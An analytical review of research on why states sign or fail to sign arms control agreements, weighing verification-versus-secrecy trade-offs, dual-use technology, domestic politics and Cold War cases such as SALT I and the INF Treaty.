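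According to the estimate, detailed inspection of atomic research would help the Soviet Union most because it knew little about American work. The United States would learn more from seeing general conditions in the Soviet Union, such as the state of the economy and the training of troops, because Soviet society was so closed. The CIA recommended leaving technical specifications out of the inspections, although this would also reduce what the United States learned.

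The CIA's estimate is unusually strong evidence because the agency wrote it in secret, long before anyone knew which negotiations would succeed. Nothing comparable exists for the Soviet side, so Coe and Vaynman rely mostly on Soviet public statements, memoirs and American assessments. According to a 1963 American paper, Moscow mainly feared that inspectors would find targets for a nuclear attack, but Soviet leaders also objected to any outside authority on their territory. That political objection would remain even if inspectors learned no secrets.

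The 1963 test ban fits the theory well. The United States thought it could detect tests in the air, in space and under water without inspections, but not all underground tests. At the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva in 1962, Alva Myrdal of Sweden had urged the nuclear powers to begin by banning tests that raised no fear of espionage. The treaty they signed the next year banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

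The failure to ban underground tests is harder to classify. In its declassified history of the Johnson years, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency says that the Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year, while the United States and Britain wanted seven. The Soviet Union was evidently willing to take some risk, and four more visits would not obviously have made that risk unbearable.

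### The 1964 freeze and SALT I

In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze the numbers and characteristics of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and of their missile defences. The United States wanted inspections to verify the freeze, and the Soviet Union considered them excessive.

American officials did not want Soviet inspectors to see everything either. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Actions*, the record of a June 1964 meeting of senior officials, shows that they agreed not to add guidance systems and re-entry vehicles to the list of parts under control. According to a paper from the same year, which Coe and Vaynman cite, inspecting re-entry vehicles could reveal sensitive information about American warheads.

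SALT I froze missile launchers in 1972 without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcome to satellites. Their best evidence is that the negotiators limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of missiles, which satellites could not reliably see. A desire for better relations on both sides would not by itself explain this choice.

The timing fits less well. The appendix dates SALT I to 1979 and says that the launch of American spy satellites changed the situation in the fifteen years after the freeze proposal. In fact, SALT I came eight years after the proposal, and American satellites had photographed the Soviet Union since 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in 1963 that both sides could already photograph each other from space.

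The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes American intelligence on the subject in 1964 as "excellent" and says the agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on it. The Soviet ambassador to the talks, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted in private that something might be possible if the United States dropped its demand for inspections, though he made no counterproposal. Satellites improved greatly between 1964 and 1972, but officials also came to trust them more, and that trust is harder to measure than the arrival of a new technology.

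The nuclear balance also changed between 1964 and 1972. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in a large American lead, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote. According to the agency's history, Moscow was unwilling to accept measures that preserved American superiority. By 1972 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, and SALT I let it keep that lead.

Soviet policy on inspections also seems to have depended on what the Soviet Union would get in return. In March 1964 its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, described that policy as "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. That year the Soviet Union said it would accept inspectors at missile launch sites under a plan that would cut both sides to small, comparable forces. The locations of those few missiles would have been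 very sensitive, because the missiles would have been its main protection against attack. The offer may not have been sincere, but it suggests that the terms of the freeze mattered as well as its inspections.

Coe and Vaynman answer such arguments by saying that even a government that wants nuclear superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, through an agreement. By the same logic, the United States could have compensated Moscow for accepting an inferior position. Such a deal is possible in their model, where the two sides can divide everything in dispute however they like, but neither government seems to have considered one in 1964.

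*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains SALT I mainly through politics. President Richard Nixon wanted to stop the Soviet build-up and needed new American weapons to bargain with, but the Vietnam War had turned much of Congress against such programmes. In 1969, funding for missile defences survived in the Senate by one vote. By late 1970 Nixon had made little progress on Vietnam or China and wanted a success. He sped up the arms talks with Soviet leaders, who wanted recognition as equals, and the two governments announced the outline of a deal in May 1971.

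This account better explains when the agreement was reached, while satellites better explain why it limited launchers. Both can explain why SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, since satellites could not count warheads and the United States wanted to keep its lead in putting several on one missile. The comparison with the freeze therefore shows that monitoring influenced the terms of SALT I, but it can't separate the effect of better satellites from that of a more equal balance.

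### The talks on intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty gives the theory its clearest support because negotiators redesigned the inspections to reveal less. Satellites could not reliably track intermediate-range missiles because their mobile launchers could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials gradually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

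The hardest problem was monitoring a Soviet missile plant that had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and would go on making the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty would allow. Opening every missile that left the plant would have revealed the SS-25's design, so American engineers developed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages, so the sensor could tell them apart by measuring the second stage through the closed canister. Soviet officials later complained that the sensor's images were a few centimetres larger than agreed, which shows how closely they watched what the sensor revealed.

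The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, wrote in his memoir that monitoring Soviet behaviour with near certainty would have put other American secrets at risk. Verification was still the main open issue in November 1987, weeks before the INF Treaty was signed. This evidence makes it hard to argue that the trade-off between verification and secrecy was unimportant.

It is less clear that the trade-off caused the earlier failure. In 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart privately worked out a compromise on missile numbers during a walk in the woods, but both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. In public, the two sides mainly disagreed about how many missiles each could keep and whether British and French missiles should count. If those disputes were enough to prevent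 a deal, better inspections would not have produced one.

Historians also credit individuals. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, argues that Nitze helped bring about the arms control advances of 1985 to 1988 by connecting President Ronald Reagan's hope of a world without nuclear weapons to a more achievable plan. The Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, from 1985.

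Politics may partly explain the redesign of the inspections. In late 1983 the Defense Department asked for ideas on monitoring factory gates, but engineers didn't settle on specific designs until 1986, when both governments were more interested in a treaty. Governments that want an agreement will work harder to find inspections they can tolerate.

The terms also changed in July 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the last 100 intermediate-range warheads that each side had planned to keep. This made verification easier, because any intermediate-range missile seen after the deadline would be a violation. The United States relaxed its inspection demands the following month.

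### Treaties that fit badly

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began to sign in 1993, is a difficult case for the theory. Many of the materials for chemical weapons have civilian uses, and a state could make the weapons in ordinary chemical plants, so inspectors need broad access. In 1984 American officials disagreed about how much access to offer. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose inspections it could not accept.

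The final treaty nevertheless lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Nearly every country has joined, including the United States, Russia and China.

The rules on managed access let the inspected state cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go. As in the INF Treaty, these rules reduce what inspectors learn, so a defender of the theory could argue that they made the trade-off mild. But if we infer from every signed treaty with inspections that the trade-off must have been mild, no such treaty could count against the theory. Members also did not use challenge inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, and states may have accepted them partly because they did not expect to face one.

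The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a clearer exception. Satellites could not reliably detect a biological weapons programme and the treaty has no inspections, so the theory predicts no deal, but the superpowers signed one. The United States lost little by signing, because it had already decided in 1969 to give up these weapons. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme, which is consistent with the theory's implication that such an agreement would not prevent cheating.

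In 1991, after learning of the Soviet programme, the United States still opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. The treaty therefore supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why states refuse inspections, but contradicts their prediction that states that refuse them will sign no agreement.

### How the ratings could mislead

Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings because they differed in period, weapons and types of state. This is a reasonable way to see how widely an explanation might apply. But they rated how severe the trade-off was themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended.

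Two of their cases show how this could affect the result. In 1932 and 1933, British officials feared that inspectors would expose the weakness of their forces, and Coe and Vaynman rate the trade-off as severe. In 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, warned the Politburo that inspectors would see the disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe and "all that shame". Coe and Vaynman rate this trade-off as mild because political leaders outvoted him and decided that the danger was mostly embarrassment. A reader who saw only the two warnings might well have rated them the same.

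Statements from the negotiations are a poor guide to how severe the security risks of inspections were. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse them and look unreasonable. A government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can also always give spying as its objection.

Officials on the same side also disagreed. In late 1964 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought better detection might soon make inspections less necessary for a full test ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep insisting on inspections until the new methods were "in being and proven". A researcher who relied on the agency's view would rate unilateral monitoring as closer to sufficient than one who relied on the Joint Chiefs' view.

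According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8, among Meeting of Committee of Principals*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed missile cuts of 50% to 75% in 1963 for three reasons. He argued that the cuts would make NATO's nuclear deterrent less credible and waste the West's nuclear superiority, and he mentioned last that he disliked the inspection provisions. The trade-off was therefore at most part of his reason for opposing the cuts.

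### What a coded test would require

A stronger test would begin with every documented attempt at arms control and rate each one before looking at the outcome. One group of coders would judge how well states could monitor the weapon without help and what access inspectors would need. They could work from technical descriptions with dates and state names removed. A second group would use internal documents from before the talks ended to judge what each government feared inspectors would learn. A third group would record the outcome.

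Separating the groups, as the Continent of International Law project did, matters because hindsight can lead coders to find a relationship where none exists. Suppose 20 of 40 attempts succeed and the trade-off has no effect. The 20 successes and the 20 failures each include five attempts with a clearly severe trade-off, five with a clearly mild one and ten ambiguous cases. If coders who know the outcomes rate the ambiguous failures as severe and the ambiguous successes as mild, the success rate will be 25% for attempts rated severe and 75% for those rated mild.

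The coders would also need to record other possible causes of failure. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American research organisation, finds that doubts about verification were only one of the problems in the test ban talks during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Both governments also faced pressure at home to resume testing and wanted to look better than the other in public. Recording only the doubts about verification would overstate their role in the failure. At a minimum, the data should include the military balance, recent changes of leader (which Vaynman found make agreements more likely) and disputes over the limits themselves.

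Such a test would need many cases. Suppose that, when unilateral monitoring is not enough, attempts succeed 20% of the time if the trade-off is severe and 50% if it is mild. With ten attempts of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −10 to 70 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with no difference. With 30 of each, it would run from about 7 to 53 points. If coders misclassified a fifth of the attempts in each group, the expected difference would fall from 30 points to 18, and even 30 attempts of each kind would probably be too few to detect it.

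The superpowers alone could not provide that many independent attempts, because their negotiations built on one another. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* likewise argues for looking beyond American and Russian experience. Smaller rivals may also have had different secrets to protect, so studying them would help show whether the trade-off matters outside the most expensive arms races. To include rivals who never negotiated, researchers would have to search government archives for proposals that officials dropped before the other side heard of them.

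## Why technology with civilian uses is harder to limit

Coe and Vaynman rated the danger of inspections separately for each negotiation. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) traces that danger to the technology itself. If some weapons are inherently hard to inspect without exposing other secrets, researchers could predict before any talks begin which ones states will struggle to limit.

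Almost every military technology has civilian uses, and states have agreed to limit many such technologies, including ships, rockets and nuclear technology, so civilian use alone can't explain why some agreements fail. Vaynman and her co-author Tristan Volpe, of the Naval Postgraduate School, argue that two properties matter. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in military organisations and the civilian economy.

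### How the two properties affect monitoring

When military and civilian versions look alike, a state can pass off violations as civilian activity, so its rival needs better intelligence or closer inspections. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability raises the minimum level of detection a deal requires. High integration lowers the maximum level the inspected state can safely allow, because inspectors see more than the weapon they are checking.

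Vaynman and Volpe illustrate this with a ban on armed drones. Inspectors who visited a civilian drone factory to check that it built no armed models could also learn how many military drones the country could produce in a war, and which factories to bomb or sabotage. They might also learn trade secrets. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power station would learn little about the country's army or navy.

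Long-range missiles since about 1970 have had high distinguishability and low integration, the combination that should create the fewest obstacles to arms control. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and military programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Soviet Union later put its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known sites above ground. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

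Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and an American official wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often locate such plants but usually couldn't tell what they were doing. States still accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they mentioned no danger to the rest of the country's defences.

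Warships are easy to distinguish from merchant ships by their heavy guns and armour. They are also highly integrated, so an inspector in a shipyard could see many other vessels. In such cases, Vaynman and Volpe expect states to rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not use inspectors.

Since 1970, the military uses of space technology have been hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, and the technology has been highly integrated into both sectors. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and armed forces and businesses both depend on satellites. The superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first talks, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American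 Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in a 1984 report that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that the disclosures from inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

The timing of these failures supports Vaynman and Volpe's argument. The superpowers signed SALT II in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalling, and they signed the INF Treaty during the last round. Poor relations alone would not explain why the same governments could agree about missiles but not about satellites. The 1984 report is weaker evidence, because the Reagan administration was pursuing missile defences in space, which a ban might have restricted. But American officials had already called verification extremely difficult in a private meeting in 1977, when the Carter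 administration was preparing to seek a ban.

### What the dataset includes

The dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used since the Industrial Revolution as weapons or as platforms, such as ships and aircraft, that carry weapons to a target. Vaynman and Volpe started from existing lists of military and economic innovations. They checked the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 to make sure they had included every technology states had limited, and used histories of failed negotiations to find others.

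Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as semiconductors, technologies that only improve other weapons, support systems such as railways, and methods of production. The appendix lists 12 examples, ten of which would fall in the dead zone, and reports no agreements to limit any of them. Adding those ten would have made the theory look stronger, but Vaynman and Volpe reasoned that states had little to gain by limiting things like electricity.

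Coders score distinguishability by comparing the military and civilian versions of a technology on four attributes: how they look, how states develop them, how states deploy them, and how quickly a state could convert one into the other. They score integration separately for the military and civilian sides, based on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. Each score is either high or low. Coders have no formula for combining the attributes, so they decide which ones matter most for each technology.

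If a technology's scores changed over time, the dataset divides its history into episodes. Five technologies have two episodes each, which brings the total to 29. For each episode, coders record whether states signed an agreement, how they monitored it, and whether they considered limits but did not agree on any. The coders also look for evidence that detection or secrecy shaped the talks.

Vaynman and Volpe do not calculate success rates, but their list of outcomes is complete enough to provide them.

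| Distinguishability and integration | Episodes with an agreement | Episodes without one | Share with an agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, low | Rockets (1970–2020), space (1957–1970) | None | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| High, high | Air defence, fixed-wing aircraft, helicopters, airships, armoured vehicles, artillery, conventional explosives, cruise missiles, drones (1982–2006), firearms (1840–2020), lasers, machine guns, ships, railcars, submarines, torpedoes | None | 16 of 16 (100%) |
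| Low, low | Biological weapons (1915–1953), chemical weapons, nuclear technology | Firearms (1520–1840), hypersonic vehicles, rockets (1944–1970) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Low, high (dead zone) | Biological weapons (1953–2020) | Cyber weapons, drones (2006–2020), motor vehicles, space (1970–2020) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

All 18 episodes with distinguishable technology produced an agreement, compared with 4 of the 11 with indistinguishable technology, which is a large difference even in such a small dataset.

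The evidence for integration is much weaker. Among the distinguishable technologies, integration makes no difference to the rate. Among the others, the gap between three in six and one in five could easily be due to chance, because a gap at least that large in the predicted direction would appear about 35% of the time even if integration had no effect.

Vaynman and Volpe would answer that integration mainly affects the kind of agreement states sign. Of the 16 highly integrated but distinguishable technologies, three appear only in terms imposed on defeated countries. For the other 13, states relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections to certain places and times. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, limited when and where inspectors could go. This pattern fits the theory. But states also relied on their own intelligence for agreements on niche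 technologies, including SALT I and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, so a lack of inspectors is not a reliable sign that integration was the reason.

### Why the success rate looks so high

An episode counts as a success if any group of states agreed to limit the technology at any time during the period, no matter how many other groups failed to. This explains why 22 of the 29 episodes overall (76%) include an agreement, even though arms control is thought to be rare.

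When cases are counted by technology, ships from 1869 to 2020 are a single success, even though Britain and Germany signed no naval treaty before 1914. Fixed-wing aircraft are also a success, although the talks between the world wars failed. A dataset of country pairs would list these failures separately. But counting by technology prevents a treaty with many members, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, from dominating the data. This method can therefore show which weapons states have been able to limit, but not how often a given pair of rivals will limit them.

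Long episodes also give states more time to reach an agreement. Suppose that states have a 20% chance of agreeing on limits to a technology in each decade. The chance of at least one agreement would be 96% over 150 years, but only 27% over the 14 years that the dataset records for recent drones. Episodes with distinguishable, highly integrated technology last 108 years on average, compared with 63 in the dead zone. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in their success rates, but length doesn't explain everything, since states signed nothing on motor vehicles in 135 years.

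The definition of an agreement is also broad, including limits on use, export controls and peace settlements. According to Vaynman and Volpe, most agreements on conventional arms such as combat aircraft followed a war. One treaty can also count as several successes. The 1990 treaty on forces in Europe limited armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, which are four separate rows in the data.

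Vaynman and Volpe record failed attempts in less detail than successful ones. They count the three rounds of anti-satellite talks as a single failure. They also count motor vehicles as a failure, although their list of outcomes includes no proposal to limit them, and they rate the lack of an agreement as strong support for their theory. But if nobody wanted to limit motor vehicles, the lack of an agreement is no more evidence about monitoring than it would be for electricity.

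### How much depends on judgement

Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons both score low on distinguishability, low on military integration and high on civilian integration. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons outside it. They treat chemical technology as niche because armies used chemical weapons only for narrow missions, but they describe biological weapons the same way.

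This choice affects the results because there are so few episodes. If chemical weapons were placed in the dead zone with biological weapons, the dead zone's success rate would rise from 20% to 33%, and the rate for indistinguishable niche technology would fall from 50% to 40%. If biological weapons were moved to the niche category instead, the rates would be 0% and 57%. The first change would also put the Chemical Weapons Convention, with its intrusive inspections, in the category where Vaynman and Volpe expect agreement to be almost impossible.

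Other scores are also open to dispute. Vaynman and Volpe treat aircraft as distinguishable throughout their history, although governments between the wars feared that airliners could become bombers. They rate air defences as highly integrated, although high cost would normally count towards a low score. They explain that decision and acknowledge that airships could fit in either of two categories. Their openness helps readers check the scores, but the scores are still subjective.

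Coders also had to decide when a technology changed. In the dataset, rockets enter the most favourable category in 1970, between the failed freeze proposal of 1964 and SALT I in 1972. Space technology enters the dead zone the same year, shortly after the Outer Space Treaty. The intelligence estimates of 1962 and 1971 independently support the change for rockets, but a researcher who knew the outcomes could easily favour dates that separated successes from failures.

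Nothing in the codebook prevents this. Coders record scores and outcomes in the same case file, and they aren't required to score a technology before learning what happened to it. They are also asked to note whether people at the time worried about telling military and civilian versions apart, so complaints made during a negotiation could influence the score that is supposed to explain its outcome.

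Vaynman and Volpe's theory is flexible, as their ratings show. They rate 23 episodes as strong support, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. The theory expects "modest" prospects for arms control over indistinguishable niche technology, which is compatible with either success or failure. In this category, they count both the success of nuclear inspections and the failure of the 1964 missile freeze as strong support.

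Vaynman's two studies also conflict on the freeze. She and Coe rated the security risk from inspections in 1964 as severe and credited SALT I to better satellites. She and Volpe coded rockets as niche, which implies a smaller security risk, and attributed the change between 1964 and SALT I mainly to missiles and space rockets becoming easier to tell apart. The explanations partly overlap, since the difference between silos and launch pads helps only if someone can photograph them. But integration measures what inspectors might learn about other weapons, and a state may be just as worried about revealing where the missiles themselves are.

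### What Vaynman and Volpe conclude about emerging technologies

A technology can become easier or harder to limit as it matures. Military rockets became easier to distinguish from civilian ones, as did military firearms after 1840. Space technology, biotechnology and drones became harder to limit and ended up in the dead zone. Small commercial drones, for instance, became cheap and widespread, and many military drones now look the same as civilian ones.

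Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the balance of power may matter less for some technologies. If China reached parity with the United States in long-range nuclear missiles, civilian uses would do little to hinder limits on them. Parity in cyber weapons or space platforms might not make limits easier to reach, even if both countries wanted restraint.

For technologies in the dead zone, where they also place AI, they recommend limiting what states do instead of what they possess. A ban on blowing up satellites, for example, would not require inspectors, because other countries can track the debris. They acknowledge that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

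In their chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe add that governments can partly choose how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. For example, governments could require military AI to use separate hardware or carry technical markers. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form "AI cartels" to set such standards, which they consider more plausible than a global treaty.

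The history of missiles suggests a limit to this idea. The Soviet Union put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, so making them look like space rockets again would have left them exposed. A marker would be much less convincing if a state could leave it off a secret system without giving anything up.

The dataset also offers less guidance on AI than its authors' confidence suggests. They describe AI as an enabling technology that changes many existing weapons, but their rules exclude enabling technologies from the dataset. Their forecast therefore rests on the theory and on five episodes involving other kinds of technology, and one of those episodes ended in a treaty.

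## Political explanations for why rivals do or do not agree

A technology's properties change slowly, but the prospects for limiting it can change within a few years. The superpowers failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in 1983 but signed the INF Treaty in 1987, although the missiles in dispute were the same. Political explanations focus on what changed in between, such as who governed each country and what those leaders could get approved at home.

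### Upheaval inside a rival

Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival can make arms control more likely, although political scientists usually expect it to make cooperation harder. She argues that this uncertainty often comes from political upheaval, by which she means changes of leader or cabinet, and public unrest such as strikes and riots. Outsiders can't tell whether such events will change a rival's foreign policy, so they become less sure of what they believed before.

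Her theory has two types of rival, one with a strong incentive to break an agreement and one with a weak incentive. A government is most uncertain when it thinks both types are equally likely. If it puts the chance of facing the type with a strong incentive at 10% or 90%, it is fairly sure which type it faces, and upheaval moves its estimate towards 50%.

Invented payoffs can show why this might lead to an agreement. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 9 without monitoring, 5 with light reporting and 2 with intrusive inspections. Reporting lowers the state's payoff by 0.4, and inspections lower it by 1.6. Having no deal is worth 0.

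| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Agreement with reporting | Agreement with inspections | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 9.05 | 8.85 | 7.80 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 4.30 | 5.10 | 4.80 | Reporting |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.10 | 2.40 | Inspections |
| 90% | −7.10 | −3.90 | −2.40 | No deal |

A state that trusted its rival but now has doubts moves from informal restraint to a lightly monitored agreement, a move Vaynman calls hedging. A state that expected cheating but is now unsure finds an agreement with inspections worth the risk, which she calls risking. A small upheaval may not change the state's choice. For example, if its estimate of the chance that the rival will cheat falls only from 90% to 75%, having no agreement is still best.

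The theory doesn't require the new leader to be a reformer, and two of Vaynman's cases involve leaders who seemed unlikely to compromise. Egypt and Israel signed their 1979 peace treaty after food riots in Egypt and the election of Menachem Begin, from Israel's right-wing Likud party. India signed the Lahore Declaration under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a Hindu nationalist whose government had tested nuclear weapons the year before. India and Pakistan were fighting at Kargil within months, so signing the declaration didn't prove that relations had improved.

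For the statistical tests, Vaynman measured upheaval with the Cross-National Time-Series data, which record government changes and unrest. Vaynman used a logit model, which estimates the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, to test whether upheaval makes two states more likely to sign. A generalised ordered logit model ranked the outcomes from no agreement to intrusive monitoring and allowed the effect of upheaval to differ at each step. A multinomial logit model treated the outcomes as unranked categories. Vaynman used United Nations voting records to estimate how similar two states' foreign policies already were.

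In the 2014 dissertation, Vaynman found that both changes of government and public unrest made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. Their effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as the theory predicts. The book also tests the results against other explanations, including satellite surveillance, nuclear weapons and democracy.

Vaynman reports the logit results as odds ratios, which can make an effect on a rare event sound larger than it is. If a pair of states has a 1% chance of signing in a quiet year, an odds ratio of 2 for upheaval raises that chance to just under 2%, so about 98% of upheavals would still pass without an agreement. If each state has a 25% chance of upheaval in any year, at least one of the two will have one in 44% of years. Because upheaval is common and usually passes without an agreement, it can't explain why rivals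 so rarely sign, though it may help explain when they do.

The data also contain fewer independent events than they seem to, because a new Soviet leader counts as an upheaval in every pair that includes the Soviet Union. UN votes can't measure relations before 1945.

Other research suggests that uncertainty can also hinder agreement. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models talks in which one government might lose an election before they end, and any early deal becomes the starting point for the next government. The threat of losing office can help the talks or make them fail. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds that states facing more uncertainty tend to limit how long an agreement lasts. An expiry date could therefore serve some of the same purpose as monitoring does in Vaynman's account, although the INF Treaty had no expiry date.

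### What a dove has to pay

An American president who signs a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argue that doves can win those votes but must pay more for them than hawks do. In their model, a politician values a level of military effort at:

U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

Here m is the share of national resources that goes to the military, and n is the same share for the rival. The first part is what remains for use at home, and the second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for. Hawks have a higher g, which means they care more about the competition.

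Suppose both countries spend 20% and a treaty would cut each to 10%. The table compares a dove with a g of 0.45 and a hawk with a g of 1.25.

| | No treaty | Both countries cut | Only the politician's country cuts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |
| Hawk | 1.425 | 1.525 | 1.317 |

A hawk and a dove both gain from a treaty if the rival complies, but only the dove would still want to sign if the rival were going to cheat. Less informed senators can therefore infer that the treaty is safe from a hawk's signature, but not from a dove's.

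A dovish president can solve this problem by winning the support of a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and knows as much about the rival as the president does. In return, the president usually agrees to more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. The endorsement can be informative even when everyone knows about the deal. The senator would demand more to support a dangerous treaty, so other senators can judge the treaty by the size of the president's concessions.

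Jimmy Carter came close to such a bargain over SALT II, offering higher defence spending, before a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear forces. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush had little trouble winning approval for similar treaties. If this pattern is general, some of the military savings from a dove's treaty will go to other weapons.

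Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia have signed since 1945. Congress approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed. Of the other two, Carter withdrew SALT II, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty 51 to 48 in 1999. The difference between the parties could be luck, since two failures distributed at random among the 15 treaties would both involve Democrats' treaties 14% of the time.

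The Senate approved 13 of 15 treaties, so it can't be directly responsible for how rare arms control is. It could be indirectly responsible if presidents avoid negotiating treaties they expect it to reject. In the model, political polarisation makes this worse because the opposing party gains more by denying the president a success. But this explanation covers only American politics, since Soviet leaders faced no comparable vote.

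Coe and Vaynman claim that domestic opposition results from inadequate monitoring. If inspectors could rule out cheating, critics would have less to object to. The model partly supports this, since good monitoring is one of the things that make a treaty safe. The test ban also fits the claim, because doubts about verification were among the main objections to it.

Monitoring does not explain two later Senate votes well. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited deployed nuclear warheads, by 94 votes to 0. The treaty had no inspections of its own, though those under START I continued for several years. New START had its own inspections, yet only 32% of the Republican senators who voted supported it. Partisanship and the demand for new weapons probably explain the difference better than monitoring does.

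### Treaties as a way to get ahead

Governments may also disagree about what arms control is for. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, people who blame war on dangerous weapons want treaties that make attack harder, while those who blame aggressive states want treaties that leave peaceful states stronger. Treaties of the second kind can set stricter limits for the rival, or equal limits on a weapon in which the rival is ahead.

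The Washington treaty of 1922 served both aims. It restricted fortified bases in the Pacific, which made attack harder, and it allowed Japan only six tons of large warships for every ten it allowed Britain or the United States.

A weaker state may accept unequal limits because it expects to do worse without them. If Japan thought that unlimited building would leave it with five tons for every ten American tons, a treaty that allowed it six was an improvement. Supporters of a treaty can also expect its benefits at different times. One group in a government may want an immediate limit on the rival, while another sees the treaty as a first step towards disarmament.

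This explanation predicts failure when one side expects to gain more by building weapons than by signing an agreement, even if both could detect any cheating. A third rival makes failure more likely. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, cite a projection that China will have 1,500 nuclear warheads by 2035 and consider treaties between Washington and Moscow alone inadequate. Suppose the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, while each of them insists on matching the United States. Inspections can't reconcile these demands. If Russia and China have 1,500 warheads each, the United States wants 3,000, and then each of the others wants 3,000 too.

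Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to gain it through an agreement, but this assumes the state can offer something its rival values enough in return. The theory of advantage is also weak, because governments sought advantage in successful negotiations as well as failed ones. To explain why some succeeded and others failed, researchers would have to measure what each side expected to gain while the talks were still under way.

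### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states can agree on arms control only when they hardly need it. In his view, hostile states won't give up the weapons their goals require, so agreements come after the hostility fades, when states have less reason to fear those weapons.

The argument still has defenders. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, reviews a century of American experience and concludes that negotiations cannot by themselves improve political relations. In the foreword, Keith Payne, a co-founder of the National Institute for Public Policy, agrees with Gray and adds that authoritarian rivals typically break limits that become inconvenient. Dodge also says that none of America's adversaries reciprocated its unilateral reductions, but this overlooks the cuts Gorbachev announced in 1991 in response to Bush's.

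The Moscow Treaty supports Gray's theory, since the two presidents signed it when relations were unusually good. SALT I fits less easily. Nixon signed it in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. A defender of the theory could say that relations between the superpowers themselves had already improved. But if signing a treaty counts as evidence that hostility had faded, no treaty could contradict the theory.

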